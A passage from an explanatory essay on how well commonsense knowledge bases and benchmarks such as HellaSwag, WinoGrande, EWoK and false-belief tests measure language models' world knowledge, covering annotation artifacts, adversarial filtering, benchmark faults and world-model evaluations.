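| TransOMCS (web text) | 18.5 million | 51% | 19.7% | 9.1% |

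The scores depend heavily on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same, as we would expect given how hard it is to decide whether to merge "hums" and "makes a low noise". They also depend on how many statements the builders removed. Before its final cleaning, Ascent++ had 7.5 million statements and loosely matched 22.1% of the human sentences.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, reports that scores of this kind are typically 5% to 13%, and concludes that the collections have a substantial gap in their coverage of human knowledge. I think that reads too much into the scores. The sentences come from people who were asked what a thing is like, or what comes to mind when they think of lions. As with the fridge, people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as the fact that a lion can't be in two places at once. A collection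 could therefore match every sentence and still lack most of what people expect of lions, or it could contain many of those expectations without scoring any higher. For example, TupleKB's leading statements about elephants include that they have skin cells, which is true but hardly anyone would think to say.

The raters' instructions for Ascent++ favoured the same kind of statement. Raters judged importance as well as truth, by imagining they had two minutes to explain a subject to a child. They could mark a statement down for being too obvious. Lenat chose Cyc's assertions because they were so basic that saying them to another person would probably be confusing or insulting, so many of Cyc's best entries would have scored poorly with these raters.

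### Do models make the collections unnecessary?

In 2020 the collections were still clearly useful. Hwang and colleagues trained a small language model on ATOMIC 2020 and had it complete statements about events and objects it hadn't seen in that training. People accepted 84.5% of its answers, compared with 73.0% for GPT-3, which was over 400 times larger.

But in the tests of Ascent++, every collection tried made GPT-3's answers worse on average. GPT-3 answered 100 everyday questions, such as what elephants eat, sometimes with the five most relevant statements from a collection. On a scale from 0 to 3, its answers averaged 2.47 for correctness with no help, 2.32 with Ascent++ and 1.32 with TransOMCS. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a list of everyday facts is even less likely to help a current model answer questions like these.

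Some researchers still want a new collection, mainly so that people can check it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They agree that language models perform very well on many tasks that need knowledge of the world, but object that this knowledge is mostly implicit and comes without guarantees. They propose a shared resource that records the source of each piece of knowledge and the circumstances in which it applies. Such a resource could help with planning a robot's movements or checking factual claims, even if a model already had every item in it.

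Researchers have also begun to build collections from language models' output. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts a graph of cultural common sense this way, much as Hu and colleagues extracted facts about named people and places from GPT-4.1. Like their list, the graph omits anything people expect but the model didn't output, so it can't supply the human total for a coverage score.

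## Crowdsourced test questions as biased samples of what people expect

Researchers can test a model on some everyday facts without having a complete collection of them. They can pay crowdworkers to write questions that any adult should be able to answer, and report what share the model gets right. The questions are a sample of what people expect, and how the workers came to write them affects what the score means.

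### How people write a test

SNLI, a large test from 2015, is a typical case. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences about it. A model then sees the caption with one of those sentences and has to say whether the sentence is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. One caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the sentences were:

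| Label | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Possibly true | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Definitely false | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often removed details to write a true sentence, added a purpose to write a possible one, and added "not" to write a false one. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample answer turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words that most strongly marked a sentence as true.

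### Guessing without the question

To test whether these habits gave away the answers, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the workers' sentences without the captions. Using only the words and pairs of words in each sentence, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later test with more varied texts, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

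Researchers call this a partial-input test, because the program receives only part of each question. If it beats chance, the questions contain annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns that reveal the answer. In SNLI, "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were all signs that a sentence was false. Sleeping rules out almost any other activity, and writers could easily replace the dogs in many of the photographs with a cat. None of the five most indicative words appeared in more than 3.2% of the false sentences, so the program must have combined many weak clues.

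Artifacts make a score too high. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses correctly on a share g of the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × g.

With three equally likely labels and no clues, the guessing rate g is one third, and a score of 90% means the model knows 85% of the answers. If artifacts raise g to 67%, the same score means it knows only 70%.

The leading models of 2018 seemed to benefit from artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues tested three of them, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that the simple program got right and 72.7% on the others. The lower score is still far better than guessing, so the model must also have used the captions.

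Multiple-choice tests allow a similar check, in which the model sees the answers but not the question. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this with Gopher, a large DeepMind model, on four tests of common sense:

| Test | Task | Chance | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
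| PIQA | Choose how to do a practical task | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | Choose how people feel or behave | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | Choose which person or thing fits a blank | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

If we use the answers-only score as g, Gopher answered about 51% of the HellaSwag questions and 27% of the PIQA questions without guessing. This correction is rough because it assumes that those questions were no easier to guess than the others. Some of the improvement that comes with size on such tests is also improvement at guessing. On HellaSwag, the smallest model in the study scored 25.8% from the answers alone, which is barely above chance.

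### The habits of a few writers

A few people may write most of a test with thousands of questions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, report that 132 people wrote the 11,096 questions they studied from CommonsenseQA, a test built from pairs of concepts in ConceptNet. Five of them wrote about 70% of the questions. By a standard measure of diversity, which divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, the test's authorship is no more diverse than if ten people had each written a tenth of the questions.

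Models can learn the habits of the people who write the questions. After training, BERT could usually identify which of the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers had written a question. Geva and colleagues then trained BERT on questions from some writers and tested it on questions from others. On OpenBookQA, a test of simple science facts, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions from small groups of new writers than on a random selection of questions. On CommonsenseQA the results were mixed, and BERT did better on questions from some new writers.

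New writers might simply have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a productive writer's questions into the training data without changing its total size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both tests, which suggests that the model had lacked exposure to the writer's style more than it had lacked knowledge.

### Removing what a model can guess

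Researchers then tried to remove artifacts automatically. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering, which uses models to pick out wrong answers that other models will find hard to spot. They:

1. took two consecutive captions from a video, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano and one about her putting her fingers on the keys
2. kept the real continuation as the right answer and had a language model write 1,023 other endings
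3. trained simple classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones
4. went through the other 20% and replaced wrong endings that the classifiers could spot with ones they found harder
5. repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than chance
6. had people remove gibberish and check that the real ending was one of the best.

People got 88% of the resulting questions right, and the best models of the time got less than 60%. But BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT could get 74.8% from the endings alone, and 60.4% even when the words in each ending were also shuffled. The original filter had removed only the differences in style that its simple classifiers could detect, and BERT could detect others.

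For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used BERT itself as the filter and a better language model to write the wrong endings. They also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides. BERT now scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The difficulty depended on the filter. In a trial that used a smaller version of BERT as the filter, the full-sized version scored 63%.

The human score on HellaSwag is also high partly because of how the questions were selected. At first, people answered only about 60% of the questions based on video captions correctly. Zellers and colleagues then replaced wrong endings that people found realistic and kept the questions with the most agreement, which raised the figure to 94%. HellaSwag therefore leaves out many situations in which people expect different things.

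WinoGrande's designers removed whole questions instead of replacing answers. Workers wrote pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small". The change makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy, so a clue in the shared words can't give away both answers. The designers used a language model to convert each question into a list of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of the questions (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, *WinoGrande*, 2019). They removed up to 500 of the questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few such questions were left. Of about 53,000 valid questions, 12,282 remained. About a third of these were no longer paired, so they lacked that safeguard.

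### What filtering does to the sample

One of the removed pairs was about a monkey who plays with some balls and ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting". A classifier can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. This pattern in the wording also reflects a fact about the world, that animals and people play with what excites them. Removing such questions makes the test harder to guess, but the test then loses an ordinary expectation.

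Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make the general objection that adversarial filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model already has them. Suppose workers write 800 questions about things breaking in a kitchen and 200 about smells, and the filtering model gets 90% of the breakage questions and 40% of the smell questions right. If we keep only the questions it gets wrong, we have 80 about breakage and 120 about smells, so smells make up 60% of the test. A filtering model with those two percentages swapped would leave 480 about breakage and 20 about smells. We can't tell from a model's score on either test how many of the original 1,000 questions it could answer.

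We could correct for this if we had the removed questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues published theirs as extra training material, so someone could test a model on both the kept and removed questions and combine the results. The combined result would apply only to the questions the workers wrote, which cover far less than everything people expect.

The workers wrote what the designers requested. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted questions about two people with contrasting traits or two objects with contrasting properties. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,267 WinoGrande questions by the kind of knowledge they required, and found far more that involved physical or social knowledge than numbers, time or space. This reflects the instructions and isn't evidence that people know less about time. Similarly, HellaSwag covers what people film or write guides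 about, and few people upload videos of events as ordinary as waiting for a kettle to boil.

These gaps are a separate problem from artifacts. Artifacts can inflate a model's score by letting it answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. With gaps, the score can be accurate for the questions in the test, but the test measures something narrower than common sense. Removing every artifact from WinoGrande would not fill these gaps, because it would not add questions about things like waiting for a kettle.

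Having language models write the questions doesn't automatically solve either problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also guess the labels of model-written sentences without seeing the sentences they were paired with. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that language models' writing has some patterns in common.

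### How many questions are faulty?

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public HellaSwag set that researchers normally use for testing:

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad grammar or spelling in a wrong answer | 68.6% |
| Bad grammar or spelling in the question | 30.9% |
| Bad grammar or spelling in the right answer | 24.1% |
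| More than one right answer | 8.0% |
| A question that makes no sense | 4.0% |
| An official answer that is not the best one | 1.1% |

The wrong answers contain the most mistakes because a 2018 language model wrote them, so a model taking the test can do well by avoiding answers in bad English. Gemini also flagged 85.1% of the questions for having a nonsensical wrong answer, but this figure is unreliable because two people who checked 100 of the questions agreed with each other about this fault only 40% of the time.

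The share of faulty questions depends on what counts as a fault. Chizhov and colleagues mention an earlier audit that found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 tests against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exams, and found that every HellaSwag question broke at least two. Many of these rules concern clarity and style, so a question can break two and still have a clear right answer. The best automatic judges disagreed with a human on nearly one in five decisions about whether a question broke a particular rule. But the flaws seem to matter, because removing questions with writing errors changed the ranking of models by more than chance would explain.

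Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of 1,267 WinoGrande questions (6.5%) for reasons such as bad grammar. They reworded the rest so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse overall. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%. Moving the blank also required a different way of scoring the answers, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

Chizhov and colleagues repeated the answers-only test on HellaSwag with ten newer models. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the question. They conclude from this that HellaSwag can't accurately measure common sense. That criticism is fair, but the models did use the questions. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, for example, scored 92% with the question and 70% without it. By the formula above, it had the knowledge to answer about 73% of the questions.

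### Is a good guess a kind of knowledge?

Someone who guesses an answer without seeing the question may still be using knowledge of the world. In SWAG, Zellers and colleagues give the example of riding a horse using a hose, which is unlikely whatever came before it. A model that rejects this ending has learned something about horses and hoses.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found evidence that models guess in this way. They gave 12 models only the answer choices from three tests of academic knowledge. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers then read the reasoning written by three of the models, which often tried to work out the missing question. When the models did this, they had reconstructed the original question in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer, but only 9% of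 the cases where they chose a wrong one.

Other guesses used no relevant knowledge. One question was about the best way to demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and the answer options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model guessed wrong. It is hard to say how common each kind of guess is, because written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and some models may have seen the questions in training.

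One reasonable way to tell patterns in the world from quirks of the test is to check whether they hold outside it. Outside the test, people still rarely ride horses with hoses, but sentences containing "nobody" are not usually false. Gururangan and colleagues note that the word "animal" is a sign that a sentence is true partly because a dog really is an animal, and they warn that removing such examples could stop models from learning this.

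This defence shows that some artifacts reflect real knowledge, but it doesn't fully justify the scores. A model might pick the right ending for a girl reaching the end of the monkey bars because the other three endings are absurd. That shows it knows those endings are absurd, but a coverage score would credit it with a different item, knowing what people do at the end of the monkey bars.

### Near-perfect scores

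Models have come close to human scores on these tests. Qwen scored 92% on HellaSwag, compared with 95.6% for people. On WinoGrande, Gevers and colleagues cite 87.5% for GPT-4, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) cites 91.2% for UNICORN, a model trained on commonsense tests, compared with 94% for people. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so they would probably do at least as well.

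Models can't do much better than people on HellaSwag without relying on something other than common sense. If 8% of the questions have two equally good answers, someone who knows everything relevant will still get about half of those wrong and lose four points. They will lose another point on questions where the official answer is not the best one, which leaves about 95%. The 8% is only a rough estimate, because the people who checked Gemini's work hardly ever picked the same extra answers. But a model that scored 99% would probably have memorised some of the questions or learned the habits of whoever wrote the answers.

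A score near 95% shows that a model can reliably tell a sensible continuation from a bad one in the kinds of situation the test covers. BERT couldn't do this in 2019, so the improvement is real even if artifacts account for some of it. The score doesn't show how the model would do in other everyday situations. After training on SWAG, BERT scored about 86% on that test but only 34.6% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. This is an extreme case, because HellaSwag uses wrong answers selected to fool BERT, and newer models handle unfamiliar questions much better. Even for them, the missing 5% doesn't measure how much of a human world model they lack, because some of those questions have no single right answer.

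## Intuitive physics and folk psychology: expectations that are generated, not stored

The questions in HellaSwag describe situations that somebody filmed or wrote about, but people can also form expectations about situations that nobody has described. Cynthia can look at a stack of dirty plates and tell whether one more will bring it down. She has never seen that stack before, so she can't have stored a belief about it. Many psychologists think people make such judgments with a generative model, a compact set of rules or a simulator that produces expectations about any number of new situations. If they are right, we might be able to compare what produces a person's expectations with what produces a language model's, without listing the expectations.

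### Will the tower fall?

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works roughly like the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. They wrote a program that judges a tower of blocks in four steps:

1. Estimate where each block is, with small random errors, because people don't see positions exactly.
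2. Simulate what happens next from those positions, using simplified physics.
3. Repeat this with different errors.
4. Average the results.

If the tower falls in 8 of 20 runs, for example, the chance of a fall comes out at 40%.

In one experiment, people looked at towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The program's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.64 for a version that used the blocks' exact positions. The random errors help because some balanced towers look precarious. People expect these towers to fall, and they often do in a simulation that starts with the blocks slightly out of place. The program also fitted people's judgements in four other tasks, such as predicting which way a tower would fall.

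### Where is the alien going?

People predict each other's actions too, using what psychologists call folk psychology, a rough theory that explains what people do by what they want and believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggested that we do this by running a model of planning backwards. If we know how someone with a certain goal would behave, we can work back from the behaviour to the goal with Bayes' rule:

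probability of the goal, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the goal × probability of the goal beforehand

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every possible goal and then scale the results to add up to 100%.

Sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot, supposedly an alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the alien's way, and in others the wall had a gap.

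Suppose the alien has two possible goals, A and B, which seem equally likely at first, and it walks around the wall. If the wall is solid, an alien heading for either goal would have to do this, so the odds stay even. Now suppose the wall has a gap that offers a shortcut to B. Perhaps 80% of aliens heading for A would still go around, but only 20% of those heading for B. The chance that this alien is heading for A is then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The viewers seemed to reason the same way, because they rated B as less likely when the alien ignored a gap.

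Baker and colleagues compared several versions of their model. The best one in this experiment assumed a 25% chance that the alien would take on a new goal after each step, so recent movements counted for more than old ones. They report that it predicted the ratings very accurately.

The calculation was easy for the maze because the researchers supplied a list of three goals. They suggest that the same approach could work for a head chef in a restaurant kitchen, where sending a cook for two raw eggs might be a step towards a frittata or a soufflé. To apply Bayes' rule there, we would need a list of everything the chef might be trying to do and a probability for each. People evidently infer the chef's goal without being given such a list, but a researcher who wants to write down what they know would have to supply one.

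### Counting the towers

Even a few objects can be arranged in too many ways to list. If each of ten blocks can be in any of 100 positions, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible scenes. A person judging one scene a second would need about three trillion years to judge them all. The total depends on how scenes are counted. If the blocks are identical, so that swapping two of them makes no difference, and no two can share a position, there are only about 17 trillion scenes.

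Both totals are finite, so we could draw scenes at random and estimate the share that a language model gets right. But that share can't be interpreted without knowing how the scenes were drawn. Suppose the blocks form a single stack, which stands only if each of the nine upper blocks is in one of 20 suitable positions out of 100. Then only 0.2⁹ of the stacks, or about one in two million, would stand. A program that always answered "it will fall" would score 99.99995% if every stack had an equal chance of being drawn, but 50% if we chose the stacks so that half of them stood.

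A generative model can replace the list of answers, but we still need a way to choose what to test. A physics simulator, for example, can produce an answer for any stack of blocks, but it doesn't determine which stacks belong in the test. If we chose the towers that toddlers build or the piles of plates that people leave by the sink, we would be adding a sampling frame that the physics doesn't contain.

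### Do people really run simulations?

A simulator would also have to obey rules of probability that people break. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely an event was, or how likely that event and another were to both happen. People consistently rated the two events together as more likely than the one alone, which can't be true. If a ball hits a jar in 8 of 20 simulated runs, it can't hit the jar and also knock it over in more than 8 of them.

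Someone who ran a few new simulations for each question might sometimes make this mistake by chance, but ratings averaged over many people should still come out in the right order. People might also simulate the scene correctly and then make an error when they turn the result into a probability. That would be consistent with the simulation theory, but it would mean that a person's answers to our questions don't always match the expectations the simulator produces.

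The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus have argued that simulation can't account for all of our everyday physical reasoning, partly because a simulator needs details that people often don't have. For example, Lucia can be confident that soup in a tightly closed jar will still be in the jar after a bus ride home, without knowing the jar's shape or how often the bus will brake. A simulation would have to start from a particular jar and journey, but a general rule about closed containers would give her the answer directly.

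Other researchers think people use shortcuts. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seemed to rely on quick, good-enough responses that adapted poorly to new situations, and says that how much people simulate is still debated. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be as flexible as simulation if they covered physical behaviour in general instead of one kind of scene. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the simulation approach to liquids, and asks whether people switch to rougher reasoning when a scene becomes too complicated to simulate.

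People's errors don't settle whether they predict by simulation. In some classic experiments, people expected an object moving along a curve to keep curving once it was free to go straight. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* argues that such mistakes come partly from how the experiments were set up, and that people's predictions are nearly optimal for most purposes. A simplified simulator could also make mistakes of this kind. But the conjunction error is harder to explain, because it would require either an addition to the simulator or a process other than simulation.

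If people use a simulator for some scenes, rules for others and shortcuts for the rest, then describing what generates their expectations means listing all of these and specifying when each applies. That list might be much shorter than a list of beliefs, but nobody has compiled it yet.

### How well do people understand a zip?

People also have less of a model than they think. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one worked, step by step. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it for geographical facts, and little or none for familiar procedures and the plots of films.

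This creates a problem for the denominator of the coverage fraction. We have mostly asked how to test whether a language model has an item, but we also need to test whether the person has it. If we ask Cynthia whether she understands how a zip works, she will say yes, and we will add "how a zip works" to the list. If we ask her to explain it, we may find she knows that pulling the slider up joins the teeth but has no idea how. The rest of the explanation would then not be part of her world model, and a language model would get no credit for supplying it.

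She might still have expectations about zips that she can't put into words, such as how a zip feels just before it jams. Someone who can't explain a mechanism may use it well. So a test based on explanations could underestimate her world model, though her own ratings of her understanding would overestimate it.

### Tests that generate their own questions

Researchers can also use rules to generate test questions. Ivanova and colleagues built the EWoK test from 880 templates covering 11 domains, such as social relations, materials and spatial relations. In one template, a person drops or lifts an object, and the question is whether the object is moving towards the ground or away from it. They filled in the names and objects in five different ways to produce 4,374 items.

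Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one of them, a piano is in front of someone called Ali, who then turns either left or right:

| Target sentence | After Ali turns left | After Ali turns right |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali. | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| The piano is left of Ali. | Doesn't fit | Fits |

A model earns half a point if it assigns "the piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn. It earns the other half if it does the reverse for "the piano is left of Ali". Guessing would score 50% on average. Because each sentence fits one context and not the other, a model can't pass by giving a higher probability to the sentence people write more often. A simple program that matched contexts to sentences by word associations scored only 39%.

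This design removes many of the accidental clues that Gururangan and colleagues found in human-written tests, but full marks can still be misleading. Suppose a model gives the "right" sentence a probability of 3% after the left turn and 2% after the right turn, and gives the "left" sentence 1% and 1.5%. It earns the full point because each sentence is more probable in the context it fits. But after the right turn, the model still gives the wrong sentence a higher probability (2%) than the correct one (1.5%), so if Ali asked it where the piano was, it would probably get the answer wrong.

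People scored 95% overall, and the best of the 20 open models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%. The gap was widest for spatial relations, where people scored 96% and the models averaged 62%. For social interactions, people scored 100% and the models averaged 86%. The newest of these models came out in 2024, so we can't infer from these scores how the models of late 2026 would do.

In one EWoK item, a bakery is north of Chao, who then turns around. Many people mistakenly accepted that the bakery was now south of Chao. The official answer is that this makes no sense, because turning around doesn't change where the bakery is. A coverage score would have to count this mistake as part of the human world model, as it would Ani's belief that whales are fish, but EWoK deducts points for it.

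The templates also don't determine how much each domain should count. EWoK has 1,130 items about people's properties, such as what they prefer, and 75 about physical dynamics, such as whether something is rolling or sliding. In a plain average over items, the first domain counts 15 times as much as the second.

### Possible, impossible and nonsensical

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish between broad kinds of event, rather than asking about particular scenes. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. Judgements about such events give some idea of the theories people rely on. For instance, people think a spell to conjure a frog out of nothing would be harder than a spell to move one, which suggests they have a sense of how badly each breaks the laws of physics.

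Lepori and colleagues took pairs of similar sentences from two categories, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer. They recorded a model's internal activity for each sentence, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then used this average to sort the sentences in new pairs into the two categories. In models with at least two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this method worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences, and often much better.

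The original pairs involved broken laws of physics, but the method also worked on other kinds of impossibility, such as sentences that broke laws of biology. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a list of impossible events. But a model could tell impossible events from probable ones without being able to work out what would happen next, so the result doesn't show that it has anything like a simulator.

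### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Psychologists often test folk psychology with stories about false beliefs. In one of them, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. Someone who keeps track of what David knows will expect him to look in the garage.

Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of this kind. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. In one story, a character misjudges what is in a bag because the label is wrong. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see inside, the model still answered as though the character believed the label. A person who uses a general theory of what others can see should have no trouble with this change.

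One reply is that the model may understand beliefs but not transparency. Ivanova and colleagues mention this dispute as a reason to test single concepts, since a model can fail on a complicated story for several reasons. Kosinski replied in 2024 with a stricter test. Each of his 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model passed a task only if it got all eight right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children.

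Kosinski's test requires a model to get all eight versions of a task right, which is better than counting a single correct answer as proof that the model has the item. But the score depends heavily on that requirement. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to answer about 96.5% of the individual stories correctly to pass 75% of the tasks, so the same answers could give a score of 75% by task or 96.5% by story.

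In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, a character saw an object being moved. The researchers also varied which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and how the final sentence began. They measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the object's old place or its new one as the ending.

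Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 human participants, who read one story each, were right 82.7% of the time, so a model that always gave the official answer would disagree with individual people about 17% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in model size. The study left out the leading closed models, so it shows what some fairly small models can learn from text but provides little evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

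Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to name the old place when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". The word "thinks" may hint that David is wrong. This bias was about as strong in people as in the average model, but people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen. So a model could match people's response to the word "thinks" and still miss most of what they infer about David.

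### Finding the way around Manhattan

A model can also give correct answers without having the structure we would expect to lie behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied systems that have a limited number of states and fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. A common test of a model of such a system is whether the next move it suggests is allowed. They use a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows to show how badly this test can fail. A program that chooses columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

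They therefore proposed two other tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same moves after both. If they lead to different states, the model should identify continuations that are possible after only one of them.

To try this out, they trained small language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that varied as though there were traffic, and some from random wanderings. The table shows how they did, with 100% as a perfect score on every test:

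| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location readable from internal activity | Treats the same state alike | Recognises what sets states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | nearly 100% |

The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers forced it to take a random detour at 1% of its turns, only 69% of its routes were valid, down from 99%. The model trained on random routes still completed 74% of its journeys when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

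When Vafa and colleagues drew a map to fit this better model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They also added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So a few random mistakes on an otherwise correct map couldn't explain the strange streets.

These results weaken a kind of evidence that seemed strong for Othello, where researchers could read the board from a model's internal activity. Researchers could usually read the taxi's location from the Manhattan models too, but those models often treated two routes to the same place as though they led to different places. The models therefore didn't consistently use the location information they contained.

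Large language models had a similar problem with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 21% on treating such sets alike.

### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model carries over to a new task. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Isaac Newton later found laws that explained their orbits and much else. The researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the remaining forces.

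If the model had learned Newton's physics from the orbits, this should have been easy. The force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and some left out the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple program that had the true masses, positions and speeds.

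The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten of the 450 force values, without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. This was a small test. The models didn't recognise that Newton's law applied, but they would surely have stated it if asked, so the result doesn't show that they lacked knowledge of the law.

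An earlier experiment with Othello suggests that models may instead learn only as much as their training task requires. When the researchers retrained a model to predict the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model's original training had required only legal moves, and it had recovered enough of the board to make them.

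A person may do something similar. Cynthia can judge whether a jar will roll off the counter without knowing Newton's laws. If she uses different shortcuts for jars and plates, a search for one formula behind her predictions might also return a nonsensical one. A language model that fails to apply Newton's law doesn't match physics, but it may still make predictions the way Cynthia does.

### A kitchen has no official map

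The Manhattan and orbit tests both require a known true model. Researchers can check whether a program treats two routes alike only if they already know that the routes lead to the same corner. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge in their papers that the 2024 tests apply only to systems with a known, finite set of states, and that the 2025 test requires researchers to specify a world model in advance.

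Nobody has an equivalent map of what people expect in a kitchen, and drawing one would be difficult even in principle. In the Manhattan test, two situations are the same state only if the same moves can follow. By that rule, hardly any two moments in a kitchen are the same, because details such as the age of the milk keep changing. Somebody would have to decide which differences to ignore, and that depends on the question being asked. For example, a slightly open fridge door matters to whether the milk will spoil but not to whether a dropped glass will break.

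We could instead use people's answers as the standard, as Battaglia and colleagues did for towers and Baker and colleagues did for mazes. For example, we could write a rule that generates stacks of plates, show a thousand of them to people and to a language model, and measure how closely their judgements match, including for stacks that look unsafe but aren't. This comparison would be sound, but only for the stacks that the rule produces.

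## Comparing similarity structure instead of counting

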